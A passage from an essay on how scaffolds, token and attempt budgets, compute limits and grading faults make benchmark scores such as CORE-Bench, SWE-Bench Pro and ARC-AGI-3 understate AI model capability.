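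A model can score much lower if it struggles with the way a scaffold expects it to use tools. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) ran DeepSeek's R1-0528 with SWE-Agent's tools and got 33%, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with Agentless. In their tests, some models often couldn't call the tools correctly, and those runs failed whether or not the model could have fixed the bug.

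This happens less with newer models. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard for September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold, so a better scaffold could add at most 3 points.

### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

The best-documented large jump is on CORE-Bench Hard. In this benchmark, an agent gets the code and data from a published paper and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. HAL first reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked this, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reported a score of 78%, or 95% after corrections to the grading.

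The new scaffold thus added 36 points and the corrections added about 17. The benchmark's designers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within the range predicted from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight such tasks and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online.

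Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%. An agent can lose a point to a grading error only if it gets most of the task right, so this kind of underestimate grows as models improve.

Kapoor doesn't say whether the team also regraded the CORE-Agent run. If the corrections applied to the same eight tasks, that run would have scored between 43% and 61%, and the effect of the scaffold would be roughly 34 to 52 points. The effect is very large with or without that regrading. The Claude Code run also cost about half as much ($87 instead of $169).

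Other Claude models gained less from Claude Code, and one did worse:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation between the rankings in these two scaffolds because Opus 4.1 dropped from first place to last. That correlation rests on four strong models with one run each, and Opus 4.1's 9-point drop amounts to only four tasks. The reliability study found high agreement (0.852) on the same benchmark, but it had 34 models, many of them so much weaker that they ranked low in any scaffold.

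Kapoor offered two possible explanations for the jump but hadn't tested either. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the instructions were the whole problem, Opus 4.5 should have done better in HAL's generalist scaffold, which doesn't have them. It did worse there, scoring 33%, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. However, HAL built both scaffolds with the same software library, smolagents, which may have worked poorly with Opus 4.5.

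### Do companies train models for their own scaffolds?

A company that makes both a model and a scaffold can fit them to each other. It can train the model in its own scaffold during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns the tools' exact format and the way the scaffold shortens old text. Its engineers can also adjust the scaffold to suit the model. Outside developers who cannot train the model can only adjust the scaffold. If joint training has a large effect, tests in a neutral scaffold will underestimate such models, and outsiders may be unable to close the gap by improving their own scaffolds.

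OpenAI has said that it made GPT-5-Codex for use in Codex, so at least some models are fitted to a scaffold. It is less clear how much this raises scores. Gundlach and colleagues present joint training of model and scaffold at Anthropic as speculation, and say they can't tell from their data whether Claude already benefits from it.

Some of the better evidence comes from CAIS, which ran OpenAI's models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2 and in Codex:

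| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The gap was 25 points for the older GPT-5. The smallest GPT-5.4 model running in Codex beat the largest one running in Terminus-2. Claude models did not show this weakness in Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% there, 3 points more than Anthropic had reported.

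Joint training would produce this result, but so would better tools in Codex that help any small model. To tell which explanation is right, CAIS would have had to run other companies' models in Codex too. *ShellBench* ran every model in every scaffold, and neither OpenAI's models nor Claude Fable 5.2 did best in their own company's product, so any effect of joint training is probably modest. Joobandi's figures for Opus 4.5 are also evidence against a large advantage from using a company's own scaffold, since the model did slightly better in Cursor, another company's product, than in Claude Code.

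These comparisons support the claim that a model can do badly in a scaffold that doesn't suit it, but not that each company's models need that company's scaffold to do their best. A direct test would train two copies of the same model in different scaffolds and then run both copies in both scaffolds, which none of these comparisons did.

### Why are these differences larger than in the experiments?

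As in the experiments, the gap between scaffolds depends a lot on how bad the worst one is. GPT-5 scored 25 points higher when CAIS ran it in Codex instead of Terminus-2, but METR found no advantage for Codex over Triframe with the same model. Both results would make sense if Terminus-2 suited GPT-5 badly and Triframe suited it well, though the tasks also differed.

HAL's scaffolds were also older than some of the models it tested. The team had expected to use the same scaffold for every model on a given benchmark, but that assumption failed with Opus 4.5. The 2026 experiments mostly paired recent models with recent scaffolds, sometimes on tasks those models nearly always solved.

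Leaderboard entries also differ in ways unrelated to the scaffold. On the public SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, Deng and colleagues gave some models 50 turns per task and others 250. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect of scaffolds with two Online Mind2Web runs that cost $171 and $1,577 and scored within two points of each other. But the runs used different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so part of the ninefold difference in cost is due to the models and their prices.

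After the CORE-Bench result, the HAL team said it might look for scaffolds that work well with particular models. This would bring each score closer to the best the model can do, but it would make it harder to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better scaffold.

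## How much do limits on tokens, attempts and computing resources hide?

Some apparent scaffold effects on scores come from differences in budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept the scaffold the same and gave models far more tokens than usual. The team, mostly from the UK's AISI, found large gains on some benchmarks and almost none on others.

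### One scaffold and much larger budgets

The team tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the hard version of HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria that doctors wrote.

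Every model ran in a simple ReAct scaffold. It had a command line and Python for the programming and maths tasks, and no tools for the other two benchmarks. The team then loosened three limits:

- Tokens: the budget ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. It covered text the model read as well as text it wrote. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of history at every step therefore uses 10 million tokens in 100 steps.
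- Context: when the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part.
- Attempts: the model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the scaffold invited it to refine the answer or try a different approach. If another model judged that the last three or more answers were equivalent, the run ended.

Each model did every task five times with oracle feedback and five times without it. Oracle feedback showed the model whether its answer was correct, and those runs ended at the first correct answer. In the other runs, the model received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer.

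McFadyen and colleagues added data from AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, all of which used oracle feedback. In one set, ten models attempted 71 short hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens each. In the other, called The Last Ones, five models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with up to 100 million tokens.

### How to read a curve of success against tokens

Suppose a model attempts a task five times with a limit of 10 million tokens. It finds the answer after 200,000 tokens in one run, and after 1.5 million, 1.8 million and 8 million in three others. The fifth run fails. With a limit of 1 million tokens the model would have scored 20%, with 2 million 60%, and with 10 million 80%. Doing this for every possible limit t, over all tasks, gives a curve:

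S(t) = (runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs)

For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the curve uses each run's best score. One set of long runs can therefore replace separate tests at many budgets if the model works the same way regardless of its limit.

The horizontal axis usually has a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the budget takes up the same width, and a straight line means that each doubling adds the same number of points. If the curve is still rising at the right-hand edge, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do in that scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat when it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling.

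A flat curve doesn't prove the model has reached its limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed it towards new ideas might have kept the curve rising.

The curve also can't fall, because a run keeps its credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When the team counted only one submission from each run without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench.

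### What did the extra tokens add?

The table gives the average gain from increasing the usual budget to the enlarged one. The ± figures probably show how much the gain varied between the six models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
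| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks, each worth about 8 points, so the average gain equals less than one and a half extra tasks solved. These tasks are also public, and the newer models may have seen them in training. The Humanity's Last Exam result is based on more questions, but the gain fell from 15.5 points with oracle feedback to 8.3 without it.

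The 1.3 points for Terminal-Bench probably understate how much its limits hide. Terminal-Bench limits time rather than tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues worked out how many tokens their own models had used by each time limit. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to 3.3 hours, the longest limit for any task, but the median limit is 15 minutes. At the short end of the range, the usual budget is about 900,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts lower and reports a gain of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million.

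On SWE-Bench Pro, a limit of 250 turns corresponds to about 16 million tokens, and raising it further adds almost nothing to scores. A limit of 50 turns corresponds to fewer than 500,000 tokens, so scores from tests with that limit could be much too low.

Readers often can't tell which limits a tester used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark scores and found that 42 didn't report a token limit, 47 didn't report a time limit and 57 didn't report a limit on turns.

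Extra tokens raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. AISI suggests that they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This fits the results on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. It fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, since models gained 8 points there without tools or feedback.

### Budgets for long tasks

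The cybersecurity exercises gave the clearest evidence of hidden ability. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier report on part of this work, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many tokens as the one before.

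A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because many tasks are repeated several times with many models. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has built a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because even one success may matter in a test for dangerous abilities.

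A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent used on 211 software and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly.

AISI also writes that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. In these figures, token use grows much faster than task length. If one minute of work takes 5,000 tokens, a 40-hour week would take 12 million at the same rate. Longer tasks clearly need larger token budgets, but how much larger is uncertain.

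Token budgets also affect time horizons. The length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. But a larger token limit for Claude Code made little difference in METR's tests, so the effect doesn't extend to every kind of work or every starting budget.

### Do newer models gain more from large budgets?

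McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between older and newer models into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model can solve at all, which they defined as solving the task in at least two separate runs.
- Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how many tokens it writes before solving one of them.

They estimated how each part changed with a model's release date, for tasks of average difficulty. The table converts their estimates into the change from the oldest model tested to the newest.

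| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Cybersecurity exercises | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

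McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability, which improved on more of the benchmarks than efficiency did. But token use sometimes fell substantially. Even on the 27 cybersecurity exercises that every model could solve, the newest model wrote about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

Newer models also often gained more from a larger budget. On the cybersecurity exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, once models had begun to solve tasks, the newer ones' scores rose faster as the budget grew. On the other three benchmarks, release date made little difference to how fast scores rose.

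Anyone who tracks progress with a single small token limit may underestimate it. Suppose an old model scores 20% with 1 million tokens and 26% with 10 million, while a new one scores 25% and 45%. A test at 1 million tokens shows 5 percentage points of progress, and a test at 10 million shows 19.

A small token budget can understate progress, but it can also exaggerate it when the new model is more efficient. If the old model needs 2 million tokens for a task and the new one needs 500,000, a test limited to 1 million makes it look as though only the new model can do the task, when both could with a larger budget.

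In AISI's cybersecurity data, a small token budget made progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, time horizons that appear to double every five months at the small budget would double about every three months at the large one. The averages also hide that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

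McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets. They used only one plain scaffold, so their curves are a lower bound on what the models could do with more elaborate ones.

### How much do extra attempts add?

Most published tests accept one answer per run. McFadyen and colleagues compared the score for the first answer with the score when any answer in the run could count:

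| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Oracle feedback clearly raised the final success rate only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. These results don't measure how often people have such feedback in real use.

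Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose 13 to 16 points with extra answers but only 0.3 points with extra tokens. The two results are compatible because models usually found their improvements within three or four submissions, before they had used 16 million tokens. On this benchmark, the usual limit on attempts hides far more of what models can do than the usual limit on tokens.

The 12.7-point gain without feedback also seems achievable in practice. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct solution tended to keep it, so nobody had to identify the correct version. A user might get much of the same gain by telling the agent to check its work and continue. On HealthBench, models often found a better answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user would need some way to pick the better answer.

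The team also compared one long run with ten independent runs, each a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Dividing the budget this way raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. The newer models gained less, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

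The HealthBench figure is probably too high. It takes the best of ten runs, and the AI grader's scores were noisy, so a single generous mistake can turn a failure into a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out because it was too generous about as often as too harsh, but that reasoning works for an average, not for the best of ten runs.

### What would perfect selection achieve?

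The same problem arises on a larger scale when researchers pick the best result from many models. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, had 21 models answer the questions in 16 benchmarks ten times each. They wanted to know how well a perfect "router" would do, meaning a system that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. Its score would be

(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

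where n is the number of questions and mᵢ is the highest chance that any of the models has on question i. Testing one model at a time misses this, because different models get different questions right.

Nobody knows the true chances, however, and estimating them from ten tries introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. A perfect router would also succeed 50% of the time, because no model is better than the others. But after ten tries each, the luckiest model will on average have answered correctly about 79% of the time. Treating 79% as that model's true chance would greatly overstate what routing can do.

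To correct for this luck, Fowler and colleagues measured how the estimate fell as they used more tries, then extrapolated to an unlimited number. They compared the results with those of a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's aptitude for the question's topic. The correction lowered the perfect router's average score only from 89.4% to 88.8%. This correction is somewhat uncertain, because in their simulations the error took about 50 tries to settle into a predictable pattern.

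| Method | Average score | Average cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
| Perfect choice of model for each question | 88.8% | 54% |
| Every model answers once, perfect choice of answer | 91.7% | 66% |
| Every model answers ten times, perfect choice of answer | 95.2% | 82% |

The paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is misleading because 82% is the share of errors that perfect selection removes, which raises the average score by 13 points. The percentage is so high partly because it averages in benchmarks on which models already made few mistakes. On one set of Python problems, for example, going from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% cut in errors. The last method also costs about 55 times as much as using the best single model.

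Perfect selection is not available in ordinary use, for the same reason that no system scored 65 in the earlier example of model X. Fowler and colleagues assume that a free and infallible judge chooses among the finished answers. With 210 answers to each question, even a very good judge would make mistakes. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, and all 210 are bad, there is an 88% chance that it accepts at least one.

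Fowler and colleagues write that the frontier is "not a deployment strategy". It also reflects what a group of models can do together, so most of the gain is not part of any single model's elicitation gap. Selection comes closest to the frontier when a program can check the answers, as with code that has thorough tests.

### Memory, processors and time

An agent that runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic had been treating these recommendations as strict limits, so its system shut down any task environment that exceeded them, even briefly. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of these shutdowns.

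In February 2026, Anthropic reported results for six settings, from strict limits to none, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks:

- At the strict limits, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. At three times the recommended resources, only 2.1% did, but the score barely changed. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.
- Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The model could now succeed with approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.
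- In total, removing the limits added 6 points.

In one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of Python packages. If limits are tight, the computer runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models avoid this by writing the necessary mathematics from scratch. Changing the limits can therefore help one model more than another, because tight limits favour economical agents and loose ones favour agents that can make use of heavy tools.

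The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving 227 tasks five times as much memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust a lead of less than 3 points unless the testers used the same documented set-up.

Time limits can hide more capability than memory limits do. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points higher in one scaffold than in another at the normal time limit, but a longer limit closed the gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the longer limit shrank the gap from 30 points to 5, so much of the higher-scoring scaffold's advantage was speed.

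Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2 in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, and scores rose by roughly 5% to 10%. This is further evidence that the 1.3-point figure in AISI's study understates the effect of the benchmark's normal limits.

Some of those limits were mistakes. Contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 had set them based on their own resource use. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and in about eight of these the computing environment or its limits could make a valid solution fail. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample time, memory and processor capacity, then choosing limits that would not affect the final scores. Agents now run out of time less often than they did in version 3.0.

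## Can a better scaffold unlock tasks that a model almost always fails?

Most models in the experiments so far could already do many of the tasks, and a better scaffold or a larger budget raised their middling scores. It is less clear that a better scaffold can make a model succeed at tasks it almost always fails. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games on which every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, a new model had scored 62.7% in one official scaffold and 99.9% in another.

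### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the 135 games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation built for the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize tried every game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two finished.

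The score depends on efficiency. If a typical successful player needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes only the first level, at human pace, scores 1/21, or 4.8%. An agent that completes all six but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. A score below 1% therefore means that a model got almost nowhere, but a score of 38% doesn't mean that it failed 62% of the levels.

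Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize produces the official scores by testing companies' models on 55 "semi-private" games, and it keeps another 55 for a competition.

### Why the official ranking ruled out custom scaffolds

ARC Prize wanted to measure the model rather than the human skill that went into a scaffold. To show the problem, it released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, much like the imaginary scaffold with all the answers in its instructions. It was also concerned about subtler help, such as strategy advice from someone who knows what the games are like. So it gave every model no tools and the same short prompt, which told the model to win the game. It listed custom scaffolds on a separate leaderboard with self-reported scores.

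When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score at 0.5%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.4% and GPT-5.4 at 0.2%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different figures, with a top score of 0.37%, probably because ARC Prize later adjusted the scoring rule.

The common prompt did not suit all models equally. The only text a model could carry from one turn to the next was its own reply, and GPT and Gemini models often replied with just a move, so they started the next turn without notes. ARC Prize announced a clearer prompt on 1 June in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43%, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, may partly reflect the old prompt.

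### From 0% to 36% in a day

Within a day of the launch, the company Symbolica reported 36% with its own scaffold, Arcgentica, in which Opus 4.6 delegates work to four other agents that explore the game, form theories, test them and carry out solutions. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) later rescored the same run at 39.0% under the newer rules.

Commenters on the forum Hacker News argued about what the result meant. One pointed out in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* that Symbolica had used the public games. Another, lairv, repeated in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* the makers' statement that the scaffold was not specific to the benchmark. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

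ARC Prize had designed the public games to be easier, so 36% and 0.5% are not directly comparable. Its current *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as the harder ones, but the early scores fit the original description. But the difference in difficulty can't explain most of the gap, because Opus 4.8 with the official prompt scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones.

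### The Duke test

In an earlier test of its own, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds, showed the researchers only three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and then ran the scaffolds on the full public set. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, up from zero without it. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with and without the scaffold.

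ARC Prize concluded that models can perceive the grid and issue moves well enough, since Opus 4.6 needed only the right strategy for TR87. It also concluded that scaffolds people build around games they have seen don't carry over to new ones. For example, The Decoder reported 97.1% on a known game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

The two scores support the first conclusion but not the second. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had seen, so the scaffold carried over to one new game but not another. The Duke team's entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an agent that searches its game logs with Python, scored 50.2% on the 25 public games. If this was the same scaffold and the team had still seen only three games, the agent must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22, even if it scored perfectly on those three.

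### Two settings that tripled a score

Official scores rose as new models came out. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol using its own scaffold.

The 38.3% is for the public games and the 7.8% is for the semi-private ones, so the two scores are not directly comparable, though news reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, set them side by side. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the scaffolds on the public games, where Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold and 38.3% in OpenAI's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

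OpenAI found two problems in the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that any customer can use. One keeps the reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history, as Codex does.

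With both settings on, Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a public game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Sol had this ability all along, but a tester using the official scaffold would have recorded a near-total failure.

OpenAI was defending its own model, but Chollet largely accepted the argument. He still ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said general settings available to all customers were acceptable, as long as testers reported them along with the cost.

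### The two official scaffolds

ARC Prize now uses two scaffolds:

- Standard gives every model the same minimal interface. The model writes notes and decides which of them to keep.
- Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. For OpenAI's models, these are retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both scaffolds on the semi-private games:

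| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in Standard at maximum effort. A larger token budget doesn't explain this, because Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter on the combinations of game and effort that it solved in both scaffolds.

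In Standard, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may play a part. The gap may also arise because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which Standard lets it keep.

Some news coverage credited the whole rise from 7.8% to 99.9% to the new model, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from Standard and the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter. Within Standard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

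ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't name the scaffolds. Its GPT-6 score matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores may come from that scaffold too.

### General support or knowledge of the games?

Astra's 37-point gain can't have come from game knowledge built into the scaffold. The semi-private games were not public, and OpenAI had developed the memory features for ordinary products such as ChatGPT and Codex. These features would help a model in any long task.

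ARC Prize still considers Standard useful because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested. But ARC Prize also warns against comparing people with agents that can run code, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. By the same reasoning, the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, since the testers could remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

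Custom scaffolds on the public games are harder to judge, because their designers could look at the games. Scores on the community leaderboard range from 5.2% to 100%. The lowest is for a version of the personal-assistant scaffold OpenClaw that had memory and could run code. The entries also use different models, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the scaffolds alone.

Fox and colleagues, from the same Duke team, ran a cleaner test. They added one feature to an ordinary coding agent: a log of every observation, move and result, which the agent can search with commands or code. Their prompt is only about 30 lines long. On the public games, the log raised the scores of three models by 16 to 21 points each. Opus 4.6 reached 42.4% with the log, so it must have scored between 21% and 27% without it. Ordinary coding tools therefore probably account for about half of its rise from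 near zero.

The log also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game whose rules are quite different from those of ARC-AGI-3 and in which one game can take more than 10,000 actions. An agent that kept its log from one game to the next scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same agent without it. Since the log helps in both settings, it probably doesn't work by supplying knowledge of ARC-AGI-3.

Entrants in ARC Prize's competition have to win games they have never seen, and the early winners used fairly plain scaffolds. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which came first, found that hand-crafted tools made its model worse. The third-placed entrant had built a system for proposing and rating several moves, but scored best with it switched off. That entrant also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

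### Letting a model build the scaffold

In 2025 and 2026, several teams built programs that search for better scaffolds by changing the prompts, tools, memory or even the entire source code. Such a program can try far more versions than an engineer can, but it may overfit them to the tasks used in the search.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, measured how much of the improvement carries over:

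1. A model, working in a general coding scaffold, wrote a complete scaffold for playing ARC-AGI-3.
2. The same model played five public games in it.
3. The model received the scores, logs and costs, and could rewrite any part of the scaffold or leave it alone. It then played the five games again and had a second chance to revise.
4. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all three versions on the other 20 public games, which had played no part in the revisions.

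They repeated this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, making 27 attempts in all.

| | Five practice games | Twenty other games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first version | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| Change after two revisions | +8.4 | +2.8 |

Two-thirds of the apparent improvement did not carry over. The 95% interval for the change on the other games runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the true average gain could be zero.

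The average combines large gains and large losses. On the 20 other games, 15 of the 27 scaffolds improved and 12 got worse. One revision fixed how GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold handled memory and limits on actions, and the score rose from 29 to 54 at about the same cost. In another Sol attempt, the revisions cut the cost by three-quarters, but the score fell from 44 to 22.

The models could keep an old version but never did. If Lehmann and Vahdati had always picked the version that scored best on the practice games, the average gain on the other games would have been 4.5 points (interval 0.8 to 8.7). They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new trial.

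Some models also played in scaffolds that other models had built. Sol's scaffolds did not help Terra and Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models, and Sol scored close to zero in Claude Sonnet's scaffolds. Doing well required both a strong player and a good scaffold.

People have done much better than these automatic revisions. Opus 5 averaged 40% with the scaffolds it had revised itself, but reached 100% on all the public games with Tycho, a scaffold designed by Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague. Tycho's designers used the full public set to choose between versions, which may explain part of its lead. Tycho also keeps the complete record of play available to the model, while Opus 5's own scaffolds relied mainly on code written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game.

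Other recent searches reviewed by Lehmann and Vahdati had mixed results on new tasks. In SEAGym, a program completed 39 of 40 planned updates while success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points. On Terminal-Bench, another search produced little average gain on tasks it had not used. A method called RRSI achieved gains that carried over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds. It limited the size of each edit and accounted for noise and cost before accepting a change.

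### A test for hidden ability

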